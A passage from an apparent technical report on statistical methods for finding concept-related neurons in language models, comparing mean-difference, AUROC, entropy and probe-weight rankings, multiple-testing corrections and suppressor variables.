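Here $\mu_j(C)$ is the neuron's average activation over words with the concept, and $\mu_j(\hat{C})$ is its average over the other words. Gurnee and colleagues also write their score without absolute value bars. Omitting the bars changes which neurons rank highest. In the miniature table at the start of the report, the absolute score ranks neurons 1 and 2 first, with gaps of 0.33. The signed score for present tense ranks them last, because both have lower averages for present-tense verbs. Neuron 4 ranks first with a gap of 0.10, and even neuron 768, whose averages are identical in the two tenses, ranks above neurons 1 and 2.

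The signed score works well for finding MLP units that activate on a concept. Hidden-state coordinates can mark a concept just as well by decreasing as by increasing, so the absolute score makes more sense for them.

### Correcting for scale

Some neurons vary far more than others, and the raw gap ignores this. Suppose the activations of two neurons follow bell curves that have the same width in both tenses:

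| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between averages | 2 | 3 |
| Standard deviation within a tense | 1.12 | 30 |
| Cohen's d | 1.79 | 0.10 |
| t with 100 verbs per tense | 12.6 | 0.7 |
| t with 10,000 verbs per tense | 126 | 7.1 |
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.53 |

The mean difference ranks neuron B first. But a threshold halfway between the two averages sorts 81 per cent of verbs correctly with neuron A and only 52 per cent with neuron B, barely better than chance. The other scores in the table all rank A first.

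Cohen's d divides the gap by the standard deviation within a tense, pooled over the two tenses, and Welch's t divides it by the standard error of the gap:

$$d = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{s_{\text{pooled}}}, \qquad t = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1 + s_0^2/n_0}}$$

Here $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of a neuron's activations on the verbs in each tense, and $n$ is the number of those verbs. If both tenses have $n$ verbs, $t = d\sqrt{n/2}$, so ranking neurons by $t$ or $d$ gives the same order. The F-statistic, which compares variation between groups with variation within them, is then $t^2$.

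Gurnee and colleagues found that the F-statistic and the raw mean difference did equally well. Scale could still matter, because their mean-difference filter could already have removed neurons like A.

Hidden states do contain coordinates like B. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) calls them rogue dimensions because their values dominate any measure of similarity between activation vectors. They react especially to full stops and to the first position in the input. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, pairs of words in first position had an average cosine similarity above 0.99, where 1 means the vectors point the same way. For words in other positions, the averages were 0.623 and 0.564.

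Such a coordinate can look like a tense neuron if verbs of one tense happen to come first in the input more often. Suppose it takes the value 300 on the first word and 0 everywhere else. If 1.5 per cent of the present-tense verbs in the data come first, as in "Is it raining?", but only 0.5 per cent of the past-tense verbs do, the averages differ by 3 and the standard deviation is about 30. Ranking by mean difference would put this coordinate above neuron A.

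Standardising creates the opposite problem. A neuron with a gap of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.01 has a d of 2 and outranks A, though its activation hardly changes. Whether such a small change affects the model's output depends on the later-layer weights that act on the neuron's output, and none of these statistics include those weights.

### Treating each neuron as a classifier

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a neuron's activation orders the examples:

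$$\text{AUROC}_j = P(a_j^+ > a_j^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(a_j^+ = a_j^-)$$

Here $a_j^+$ is the neuron's activation on a random example with the concept, and $a_j^-$ is its activation on a random example without it. A score of 0.5 is chance, 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is a perfectly reversed one. Only the order of the activations matters, so multiplying them all by ten doesn't change the score, and a few enormous values change it little. The rogue coordinate above would score 0.505. If the activations with and without the concept follow bell curves of equal width, AUROC equals $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The figures for A and B come from this formula.

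*Whispering Experts* (2024) uses AUROC to find neurons linked to toxic language. It reduces the activation of every neuron above 0.5 by the fraction $2(\text{AUROC} - 0.5)$, so a neuron at 0.52 loses 4 per cent of its activation and one at 0.9 loses 80 per cent. It leaves neurons below 0.5, which respond more to harmless text, unchanged. The cut-off would be nearly useless on its own, since about half of all neurons unrelated to toxicity should land above 0.5 by chance, but its exact position matters much less because the method barely changes neurons just above it. *SGM* (2025) applies the same scheme to models that process images as well as text, with an adjustable threshold in place of 0.5.

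Average precision gives more weight to the strongest activations. To compute it, Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2020), in *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*, sort sentences by a neuron's activation, highest first. At each sentence that contains the concept, they compute the share of sentences so far that contain it, and they average these shares. For past tense in the miniature table, neurons 1 and 3 both have an AUROC of 0.67, but their average precisions are 0.83 and 0.76. Neuron 1 scores higher because its two highest activations belong to past-tense verbs. Chance level for average precision is roughly the share of examples that have the concept, so a score of 0.5 could be well above chance on one dataset and no better than chance on another.

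Suau and colleagues scored 414,720 units in the large version of GPT-2, from the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer, for 1,641 word meanings. The scores depended heavily on the choice of examples without the concept. For most meanings, these were sentences that lacked the word, so a unit that merely detects the word "note" could score highly for musical notes. For the other 297 meanings, they were sentences that used the same word in another sense. In the first group, 15 per cent of meanings had at least one unit that reached 0.997, while in the second only 3.4 per cent had one that reached even 0.985.

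Intersection over union also concentrates on strong activations, but needs a threshold $\delta$, usually a high percentile of the neuron's own activations:

$$\text{IoU}(j, C) = \frac{\#\{w : z_{j,w} > \delta \text{ and } w \in C\}}{\#\{w : z_{j,w} > \delta \text{ or } w \in C\}}$$

Here $z_{j,w}$ is the neuron's activation on word $w$. Suppose a text of 1,000 words has 50 past-tense verbs and the threshold keeps a neuron's top 50 activations. If 40 of them fall on those verbs, the score is 40/60, or 0.67. If the threshold keeps only the top five, the score can't exceed 5/50, or 0.1, even when all five fall on past-tense verbs. A threshold that suits a common concept may therefore be wrong for a rare one.

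Mutual information is the most general of these scores. It measures how far knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the label:

$$I(a_j; y) = H(y) - H(y \mid a_j)$$

$H$ is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. Any difference between the two distributions of activations affects the score, whether in their averages, widths or shapes. Researchers must estimate the score from a limited number of examples, for instance with the nearest-neighbour method that Gurnee and colleagues used.

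### Counting how often a neuron fires

Work on language-specific neurons mostly uses a statistic that ignores the strength of activations. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, treat an MLP unit as active on a word, or on a piece of one, if its value there is above zero. They estimate the probability $p_j^k$ that unit $j$ is active in language $k$, rescale these probabilities so that they add up to 1, and take the entropy:

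$$\tilde{p}_j^{\,k} = \frac{p_j^k}{\sum_{k'} p_j^{k'}}, \qquad \text{LAPE}_j = -\sum_k \tilde{p}_j^{\,k} \log \tilde{p}_j^{\,k}$$

A neuron has low language activation probability entropy (LAPE) if it fires mainly in one or two languages. With three languages, a neuron that fires equally often in all of them scores 1.10, the maximum. One that fires on 60 per cent of French words and 3 per cent of words in each of the other two languages scores 0.37.

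A unit that fires on 0.6 per cent of French words and 0.03 per cent of the others also scores 0.37, although it is almost always off. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) gives this as the reason for also requiring a minimum firing rate. Tang and colleagues kept the 1 per cent of units with the lowest entropy, and assigned a unit to a language only if its firing probability in that language was above the 95th percentile of all measured probabilities. In the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, a unit had to fire on more than 51.5 per cent of the text.

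A high firing rate alone would not be enough to identify neurons specific to one language. As a baseline, *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) selects all neurons that stay active throughout every sentence of a language. The resulting sets are large and overlap heavily between languages, since a neuron that is always active would qualify for every language.

The label "language-specific" is imprecise even with the entropy condition. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that a unit shared by several languages still counts as specific to each of them if its entropy is low enough. Tang and colleagues selected about 23,000 units in the 70-billion-parameter model, but their lists for seven languages total 34,527 entries, an average of about 1.5 lists per unit. Chinese and Japanese shared about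 a quarter of their units, probably because the two languages share characters. Some of these units may well respond to a script rather than a language.

English had only 836 units, while each of the other six languages had about 5,000 or more. Tang and colleagues suspect that English needs fewer because it dominates the training data. The statistic alone could also produce this result, because a unit that is essential for English but also fires in French and Spanish has high entropy and is excluded.

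### What one neuron at a time leaves out

All of these scores are calculated for each neuron separately. Neurons 3 and 4 of the miniature table together sort every verb correctly, but their scores don't reflect this. The scores also don't show whether two high-ranking neurons carry the same signal, so the top ten could be near-copies of one another.

The same property may make these rankings more stable, because a neuron doesn't rank lower when another neuron has nearly the same activations. Antverg and Belinkov ranked neurons in multilingual BERT for grammatical number. The top 100 neurons by mean difference for Spanish and the top 100 for French had 70 in common, compared with 13 expected by chance. Rankings from the greedy Gaussian probe rarely agreed across languages.

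Mean-based scores also miss neurons whose activations differ between classes in spread but not in mean. Suppose a neuron averages 0 in both tenses, with a standard deviation of 1 for past-tense verbs and 3 for present-tense ones. Its mean difference, d and t are all zero. If the distributions are symmetrical, its AUROC is 0.5, and it fires half the time in each tense, so its entropy is at its maximum. Yet guessing "present" whenever the activation is beyond about 1.6 in either direction would be right for 74 per cent of verbs. Mutual information would detect this difference in spread.

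### Significance and size

A ranking always puts some neuron first, even if no neuron is related to the concept. A significance test on each neuron can check for this, but at the usual threshold of p < 0.05, about one in twenty unrelated neurons will pass by chance. If none of BERT's 9,984 hidden-state coordinates were related to tense, about 500 would still pass as "tense neurons".

Neuroscience has a well-known example of the same mistake. In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. An analysis that didn't correct for the number of tests found active regions in the salmon's brain. *Go Figure* (2025) recounts that when they added the correction, they found none.

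The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which for BERT gives p < 0.000005. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false positives among the selected neurons. With $m$ neurons in order of their p-values, it finds

$$k = \max\Big\{j : p_{(j)} \le \frac{j\alpha}{m}\Big\}$$

and keeps the first $k$. To keep 500 of BERT's 9,984 coordinates at $\alpha = 0.05$, the 500th p-value would have to be 0.0025 or less. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), which applies the procedure to clusters of neurons, notes that it relies on independent tests. Neurons in the same layer are usually correlated, so the guarantee is only approximate here.

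Neither correction measures how large a difference is. With 100 verbs per tense, neuron B has a t of 0.7, which is far from significant. With 10,000 verbs per tense, its t is 7.1, which passes even the Bonferroni threshold, but its AUROC is still 0.53. It is easy to collect that many examples with a language model, so a small p-value may be due more to the amount of text than to the neuron.

*Atomic Literary Styling* (Enkhbayar, 2025) compared GPT-2's activations on Herman Melville's story *Bartleby, the Scrivener* and on an imitation by GPT-4. Of 32,768 MLP units, 27,122 differed at p < 0.05. Chance would account for about 1,600, so most of the differences are probably real, but a test that selects 83 per cent of the units barely narrows the choice. The reported effect sizes are also inconsistent: the average size of d is about 0.1 and the maximum 1.4 in the text, but 0.45 and 3.12 in a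 table. With about 150 passages on each side, significance requires a d of at least 0.22, so the average can't be 0.1 if 83 per cent of the units passed.

Even a large, statistically significant difference may have nothing to do with what the model has learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) ran 300 film-review sentences through an untrained BERT with random weights. Several directions in its activations correlated with sentiment at p < 0.05. Correcting for multiple tests removes these correlations, but it would not remove every such result, because the activations of a random network still carry information about which words a sentence contains. The paper therefore recommends running the same analysis on a randomised copy of the network and counting only the amount by which the trained model's result exceeds the copy's. For tense, a researcher would rank neurons in both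 networks and measure how far the trained model's best scores exceed the random one's.

### Where recent papers draw the line

Most papers from 2025 and 2026 set the cut-off at a fixed share or number of neurons. LAPE is still common for languages, as in *Language Arithmetics* (2025) and *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026). *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) applies it to programming languages. *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Choenni and colleagues, 2025) compares several scores on questions about images from 25 cultural groups. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (Harada and Hamada, 2026) uses average precision to find units for the Big Five personality traits.

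| Source | Concept | Score | Neurons kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Language | LAPE | Lowest 1%, with a minimum firing rate |
| *Language Arithmetics* | Language | LAPE | Lowest 1% to 5%, with a minimum firing rate |
| *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* | Programming language | LAPE | About 400, with a minimum firing rate |
| Zhao and colleagues | Culture | Four scores based on firing rates | Top 1% for each culture |
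| Enkhbayar | Literary style | Cohen's d | Top 500 |
| Harada and Hamada | Personality trait | Average precision | Top 1,000, 10% or 30%, depending on the experiment |

One score that Zhao and colleagues compare, mean activation difference, is actually a unit's firing probability for one culture minus its average firing probability over all cultures. They worry that a large difference may only reflect a unit that varies a lot, so they propose the contrastive activation margin, which subtracts the second-highest firing probability from the highest. Suppose one unit fires at rates of 0.60, 0.55, 0.05 and 0.05 in four cultures, and another at 0.50, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20. For the first culture, the difference from the average is higher for the first unit (0.29 against 0.23), but the margin is higher for the second (0.30 against 0.05) because the first unit fires almost as often for another culture.

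Their evidence for the worry is ambiguous. In one model, 12.27 per cent of units had firing probabilities whose standard deviation across cultures was larger than their average. But a perfect culture neuron would also meet this condition. For example, a unit that fires at a rate of 0.5 for one of 25 cultures and never for the others has an average of 0.02 and a standard deviation of about 0.1.

Selecting a fixed share of neurons makes methods easier to compare, but it returns the same number of neurons even if none of them is related to the concept. The risk of selecting unrelated neurons is greatest with few examples. Harada and Hamada had 60 questionnaire items, twelve per trait, and Llama 3 8B has roughly 459,000 MLP units. If none of the units had any connection to personality, the best 1,000 for a trait would still have an AUROC of about 0.77 or more on those items. The units selected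 for different traits overlapped much less than chance would predict, but some of that is inevitable because each trait's items serve as negative examples for the other four. A unit that ranks the extraversion items highest can't also rank the agreeableness items highest.

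## Why do the two rules pick different neurons?

A neuron's mean difference depends only on its own activations, while its weight in a probe also depends on which other neurons the probe can use. For idealised activations, one equation connects the two rankings and shows when they agree.

### From mean differences to weights

Suppose the activations of past-tense and present-tense verbs each follow a multivariate Gaussian, with different averages but the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Bayes' rule then gives the best possible prediction. The logarithm of each Gaussian contains the term $\mathbf{x}^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{x}$, which is the same for both tenses and so cancels in the comparison. What remains is linear in the activations:

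$$\log\frac{P(\text{past}\mid\mathbf{x})}{P(\text{present}\mid\mathbf{x})} = \delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{x} + \text{constant}$$

Here $\delta$ lists the mean differences, past minus present. The best classifier is therefore a linear probe with weights

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \delta = \Sigma w$$

Statisticians call this classifier linear discriminant analysis. A logistic regression probe without a penalty approaches the same weights (up to the sign convention) as the number of verbs grows. One rule ranks neurons by the size of their entries in $w$, and the other by the size of their entries in $\delta$.

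For a single neuron $j$, the equation becomes

$$w_j = \frac{\delta_j - \hat\delta_j}{s_j^2}$$

where $\hat\delta_j$ is the gap one would predict for neuron $j$ from the other neurons' gaps, given how they vary together within a tense, and $s_j^2$ is the part of its variance that the other neurons can't predict. A neuron gets a large weight if its gap is far from the predicted one, even if the gap itself is zero.

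If the neurons are uncorrelated, the predicted gap is zero and the weight is the gap divided by the neuron's variance. The two rules then give the same order if all neurons have the same variance, but differences in variance alone can reverse it. Neurons A and B from the previous section, with gaps of 2 and 3 and standard deviations of 1.12 and 30, would have weights of 1.6 and 0.003. Dividing each neuron's activation by its standard deviation within a tense removes this disagreement, since both rules then rank uncorrelated neurons by Cohen's d. It doesn't remove disagreements that come from correlation.

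### When neurons share noise

Consider a new example with two neurons, where the label $y$ is +1 for past tense and −1 for present tense:

$$\text{neuron 1} = y + n + e_1, \qquad \text{neuron 2} = n + e_2$$

Both neurons contain the noise $n$, which has variance 1, and each has some noise of its own with variance 0.25. All the noise is independent of tense. The shared part could be the verb's position in the sentence, for example. Neuron 1 would then carry tense blurred by position, and neuron 2 only position. The equation gives

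$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}1.25 & 1\\ 1 & 1.25\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \delta = \begin{pmatrix}2\\ 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad w = \frac{1}{0.5625}\begin{pmatrix}1.25 & -1\\ -1 & 1.25\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2\\ 0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}4.44\\ -3.56\end{pmatrix}$$

Neuron 2 has no mean difference between the tenses, yet its weight is four-fifths the size of neuron 1's. Within a tense, neuron 2 rises by 0.8 on average when neuron 1 rises by 1, so neuron 1's mean difference of 2 predicts a mean difference of 1.6 for neuron 2. The actual difference is 0, which is 1.6 below the prediction. The part of neuron 2's variance that neuron 1 doesn't predict is 0.45, so neuron 2's weight is −1.6/0.45, or −3.56.

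With equal numbers of verbs in each tense, neuron 1 alone sorts 81 per cent of them correctly and neuron 2 alone 50 per cent, which is chance. Together they sort 93 per cent correctly, because subtracting part of neuron 2's activation from neuron 1's removes most of the shared noise $n$. Subtracting all of neuron 2's activation would cancel $n$ completely but add more of neuron 2's own noise, and accuracy would be 92 per cent.

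Based on neuron 1 alone, a verb with an activation of 0.5 has a 69 per cent probability of being in the past tense. If neuron 2's activation is 1.5, the probability falls to 4 per cent, because position explains neuron 1's positive value. If neuron 2's activation is −0.5, the probability rises to 98 per cent.

A variable like neuron 2 is a suppressor. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) describes it as independent of the label on its own but informative about the label once another variable is known. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally changes with age, so a model that predicts the disease may need a patient's age to detect an unusual reading. Age would then have a large weight although it is unrelated to the disease.

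Suppressors can arise in logistic regression as well as in the Gaussian formula. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) shows that when two weight vectors give the same average outputs, the expected likelihood in logistic regression is higher for the one whose output varies less, though the proof treats that variation as Gaussian. In the example, neuron 1 alone gives average outputs of +1 and −1, with a variance of 1.25 within each tense. Subtracting 0.8 times neuron 2 leaves the averages unchanged but reduces the variance to 0.45, so training favours the subtraction.

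Correlation also means that a neuron with a weight near zero may still respond to tense, and that the sign of a weight doesn't show which tense raises the neuron's activation. Suppose neurons C and D both have variance 1, their correlation within a tense is 0.8, and their gaps are 2 and 1.6. Neuron D alone sorts 79 per cent of verbs correctly, but its weight is zero because its gap is exactly what we would predict from neuron C's (0.8 × 2). If neuron D's gap were 1 instead, its weight would be −1.67, even though it would still be more active on past-tense verbs.

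### When neurons duplicate each other

If we add neuron 3, an exact copy of neuron 1, the covariance matrix no longer has an inverse. Any two weights on the copies that add up to 4.44 give the same predictions, so only the penalty can determine how the weight is split.

A light L2 penalty splits the weight evenly between neurons 1 and 3, so each gets about 2.22. Neuron 2 keeps its weight of −3.56 and moves to the top of the ranking, although on its own it contains no information about tense. With ten identical neurons instead of two, each would have a weight of about 0.44, and all ten would rank below neuron 2.

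An L1 penalty does not determine the split, so the ranking depends on the details of the training algorithm. Neuron 1 ranks first if its share of the 4.44 is above 3.56, neuron 2 ranks first if that share is between 0.89 and 3.56, and neuron 3 ranks first if that share is below 0.89.

Greedy selection starts with neuron 1 or its copy, because each sorts 81 per cent of verbs alone. It then adds neuron 2, which raises accuracy to 93 per cent, while the other copy would add nothing. The mean difference puts the two copies first and neuron 2 last. The table shows how well a new probe would do on the neurons that each rule ranks highest:

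| Rule | Order | Accuracy with top 1 | Accuracy with top 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 1 and 3 tied, then 2 | 81% | 81% |
| L2 probe weights | 2, then 1 and 3 tied | 50% | 93% |
| L1 probe weights | Depends on the split | 50% or 81% | 93% |
| Greedy selection | 1 or 3, then 2, then the other copy | 81% | 93% |

Ranking by L2 weights picks the worst single neuron but the best pair, because the weights come from a probe that uses all three neurons, and neuron 2 is useless without one of the others. Greedy selection avoids this problem here because it adds neuron 2 only after neuron 1 or 3. Ranking by mean difference has the opposite weakness, because the second neuron it picks adds nothing to the first.

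Exact copies are probably rare in a language model, but strongly correlated neurons, like Cavus and colleagues' hallucination units, are not.

### How the penalty changes the ranking

The L2 penalty does more than divide weight between copies. As it grows, it also moves the probe's ranking towards the mean-difference ranking. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, derive this for ridge regression, a linear probe that minimises squared error plus an L2 penalty. They describe the activations by their principal directions, which are combinations of neurons that are uncorrelated with one another. The weight on each direction $v$ is

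$$w_v = \frac{\operatorname{cov}_v}{\sigma_v^2 + \lambda/N}$$

where $\operatorname{cov}_v$ is the direction's covariance with the label, $\sigma_v^2$ is its variance, $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty and $N$ is the number of examples. Without a penalty, a direction with little variance can get a large weight from a small covariance. With a very large penalty, the variance hardly matters and the weights become proportional to the covariances. For a label with two values, a neuron's covariance with the label is proportional to its mean difference, so the two rules then give the same ranking.

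In the three-neuron example, the ratio of neuron 2's weight to that of either copy, ignoring sign, is $2/(1.25 + \lambda/N)$. It falls from 1.6 without a penalty to 1 when $\lambda/N$ reaches 0.75, and beyond that point the two copies rank above neuron 2. Accuracy is 91 per cent at the crossover, compared with 93 per cent without a penalty. Two researchers using different penalties could therefore train similarly accurate probes on the same verbs and report different top neurons.

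The equation also explains why unpenalised weights are unreliable when data are limited. A direction unrelated to tense will still have a small covariance with the label in any finite sample. For a label of ±1, Emneby and colleagues' formula gives a typical resulting weight of $1/(\sigma_v\sqrt{N})$. With 1,000 verbs, that is about 0.03 for a direction with a standard deviation of 1, but 3.2 for one with a standard deviation of 0.01. The corresponding error in a mean difference is proportional to $\sigma_v$, so it is smaller for directions that vary less.

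In this simple model, collinearity, variance and regularisation can all change the order of the weights, as Torroba Hennigen and colleagues suspected. The regularisation penalty can cause a misleading ranking or correct one.

### The same problem in brain imaging

Neuroscientists had this argument before researchers ranked neurons in BERT. They train classifiers on signals from many electrodes or small regions of a brain scan, and they commonly treated the weights as a map of where the brain responds. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) showed that such maps can be wrong. In one example, a channel that contains no information about the experimental condition gets twice the weight of the channel that contains all of it. The informative channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the condition and the other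 channel has a correlation of only 0.04, but their weighted sum has a correlation of 0.92.

Whether this matters depends on the purpose. The weighted sum is the right choice for a computer that decodes a paralysed patient's intentions, because it predicts them most accurately. But a surgeon who used the same weights to decide where to cut could remove healthy tissue and miss the diseased region.

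Haufe and colleagues distinguish the weights, which extract a signal, from what they call the activation pattern, which shows how strongly the signal appears in each channel. For a single label, they convert one into the other with

$$a = \frac{\Sigma_x w}{\operatorname{Var}(\hat{s})}$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance of the activations over all examples and $\hat{s}$ is the probe's output. The result is each channel's covariance with the probe's output, up to a constant. In the two-neuron example, the weights (4.44, −3.56) become a multiple of (2, 0). With the copy added, every way of splitting the weight between neurons 1 and 3 gives a multiple of (2, 0, 2), so the arbitrary choice under an L1 penalty no longer affects the ranking.

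These are the mean differences. For least-squares regression and linear discriminant analysis without a penalty, Haufe and colleagues prove that the conversion gives each channel's covariance with the label, which can be computed without a probe. Training such a probe on tense and converting its weights would therefore give the same ranking as the mean differences. For penalised or logistic probes the match is approximate, and a probe that extracts the signal poorly will give a poor pattern.

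Haufe and colleagues also tested how well each method recovers a known pattern. They simulated 100 datasets with 64 channels, in which a signal made up 10 per cent of the data, a distractor 60 per cent and noise the rest. The table gives the correlation of each estimate with the true pattern:

| Estimate | Correlation with the true pattern |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression weights, no penalty | 0.44 |
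| Logistic regression weights, L1 penalty | 0.65 |
| Logistic regression weights, L2 penalty | 0.76 |
| Each channel's correlation with the label | 0.87 |
| Each channel's covariance with the label | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| Converted weights | 0.96 to 0.99 |

All three probes had large weights in a corner of the grid that contained the distractor but no signal. These weights recurred across datasets, so neither collecting more data nor testing whether they differed from zero would have revealed that they didn't reflect signal. Haufe and colleagues conclude that penalties don't make weights interpretable, and add that a sparse probe can extract a signal spread over many channels. However, their figures suggest that penalties help somewhat, which fits Emneby and colleagues' formula.

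Correlation scored lower because the distractor increased the variance of the channels where it overlapped the signal. This lowered those channels' correlation with the label, although the signal was just as strong there. Cohen's d also divides by the spread, so it can give a low score to a neuron that carries tense along with a lot of other information. But Haufe and colleagues also describe the reverse case, where a huge artefact is slightly associated with the label and dominates the covariances. The rogue dimensions of BERT-like models, described in the previous section, are like this artefact, so the raw gap isn't always the safer choice.

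Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, replied that the danger was real but limited. They took recordings from electrodes inside one patient's skull, added an artificial signal to some of the 38 usable channels, and varied its strength and the number of channels that carried it. Channels without the signal rarely reached the top ten by weight, and did so mainly when the signal was weak. Testing each channel separately missed many channels that carried the signal when it was weak, and flagged some that didn't carry it when it was strong.

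Signal strength would not change the order of the weights $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, because doubling every gap doubles every weight. It probably matters for the support vector machine that Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda used, because that classifier's loss is zero for examples it gets right by a clear margin. When the signal is strong, most examples meet this condition, so cancelling noise gains little. Their result is therefore reassuring about strong signals, but they admit that it isn't easy to tell whether a real dataset is one of the safe cases.

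### How far apart are the two in language models?

In hidden states, the similarity between a probe's weights and its activation pattern varies a great deal. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) copied hidden states from a model's step-by-step solutions into runs where it had to answer immediately. They trained 150 probes to predict which states would lead to the right answer, one for each combination of 25 tasks, three layers and two models. The median cosine similarity was 0.30 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

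The pattern and the mean difference, by contrast, had a median similarity of 0.99. This is close to what the algebra requires, so it confirms that the conversion works but isn't separate evidence for the mean difference. Some of the distance between the weights and the pattern may also come from scale rather than suppressors. Mehrafarin and Konstas standardised each neuron for training and then expressed the weights in the original units, which increases the weights of neurons that vary little. A low cosine makes different rankings likely, but Mehrafarin and Konstas did not compare rankings of individual neurons.

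The weights also varied more with the training data than the mean differences did. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and compared the two versions that differed most. The median similarity was 0.82 for Llama's weights and 0.84 for Qwen's, compared with 0.99 for the mean differences. This is a lenient test, because any two versions share most of their training questions.

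*Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) used a stricter split, in which the two halves of the data shared no topics. For English text in a model labelled E2B, directions from the two halves had an average similarity of 0.858 for mean differences and 0.516 for probe weights. For Hausa the figures were 0.708 and 0.298. For Yoruba they were 0.105 and −0.016, so neither method gave a repeatable direction. The comparison used a single fixed penalty and a layer that was not chosen for the probe's stability. A stronger penalty might have narrowed the gap between the two methods.

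Other concepts show almost no disagreement between the two rules. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), the weights of a logistic regression probe for compassion had an average similarity of 0.99 with the mean difference in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty, the figures were 0.94 and 0.80. The paper attributes the lower figure to greater overlap between honest and dishonest examples in Qwen, which makes the probe's direction rotate to improve accuracy. This is consistent with Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda's finding, since a probe gains little by cancelling noise when the classes are well separated. But a strong penalty would also keep the probe's direction close to the mean difference, so the high figures don't show that the neurons were uncorrelated.

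There are also signs of noise cancellation in a language model. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of how models handle conflicting instructions, applied $\delta$, $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ and logistic regression to Llama-3.1-8B. All three separated the two classes cleanly. An example's score was still related to the largest source of remaining variation in the activations with $\delta$, but not with the other two methods, as one would expect if those two had subtracted shared noise. The plots come from different layers, though, so the method may not be the only cause of the difference.

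### Is neuron 2 a tense neuron?

The examples so far may seem to favour the mean difference, because it ignores a neuron that contains no information about tense. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) defends that position. It argues that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically related to the target, however much it influences a classifier's decisions. Neuron 2 is not a tense neuron by that definition, even if its weight is large.

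But neuron 2 does help to decode tense, and the model may use it that way. A unit in the next MLP layer also computes a weighted sum of its inputs. Suppose one has a weight of 1 on neuron 1 and −0.8 on neuron 2. Its input would separate past from present verbs with 93 per cent accuracy, and setting neuron 2 to zero would reduce this to 81 per cent. An account of how the model handles tense would then be incomplete without neuron 2. If the unit had a weight on neuron 1 alone, setting neuron 2 to zero would not change its input. The activations and labels are identical in both cases, so no ranking computed from them can distinguish the two.

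A large mean difference can also be ambiguous, because the neuron may respond to something correlated with tense. If past-tense verbs in the data appear mostly in stories, a neuron that responds to stories will have a large difference in mean activation between the tenses. Haufe and colleagues warn that such correlated signals affect every method they consider. A probe would often give the story neuron some weight too, because knowing that a text is a story helps predict tense in that dataset.

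The mean difference therefore picks neurons whose average activation changes with the concept, for whatever reason. It is suitable for finding where a concept appears, including all the copies. Selecting sets by a probe's performance picks neurons that together decode the concept well, which may include suppressors and leave out copies. Probe weights are only a rough guide to such sets, because they describe each neuron's contribution when all the others are available. In the three-neuron example, the best pair for decoding tense must include neuron 2, which is not in the pair that varies with tense.

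## What does a probe's success fail to show?

Ranking neurons with a probe makes sense only if the probe's accuracy reflects what the activations contain. But Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that accuracy also depends on the type of probe, the labelled examples and the model's training data. A probe can predict tense well for reasons that have little to do with how the model represents tense, or fail even though the activations contain the information. Ranking neurons directly by their activations avoids classifier errors, but it uses the same labelled examples and so shares several of these problems.

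### Memorising words

A probe can learn which label goes with which word, as long as the activations identify the word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced the control task that Durrani and colleagues later used to check for this. They took a real task, labelling each word with one of 45 parts of speech, and built a control task to match it:

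1. Give each distinct word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawing each tag as often as it occurs in the real data.
2. Keep that tag for the word in every sentence, whatever its grammatical role.
3. Train the same kind of probe on the random tags and test it on new sentences.

In a version for tense, each word gets a random tag that it keeps wherever it occurs, so "walked" might be labeled present and "sings" past. Grammar doesn't predict these tags, so the probe has to identify each word and reproduce its tag from training. It does no better than chance on words that weren't in the training data. Selectivity is again the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones.

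Hewitt and Liang probed the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018 built from recurrent networks:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to 10 combinations of neurons | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

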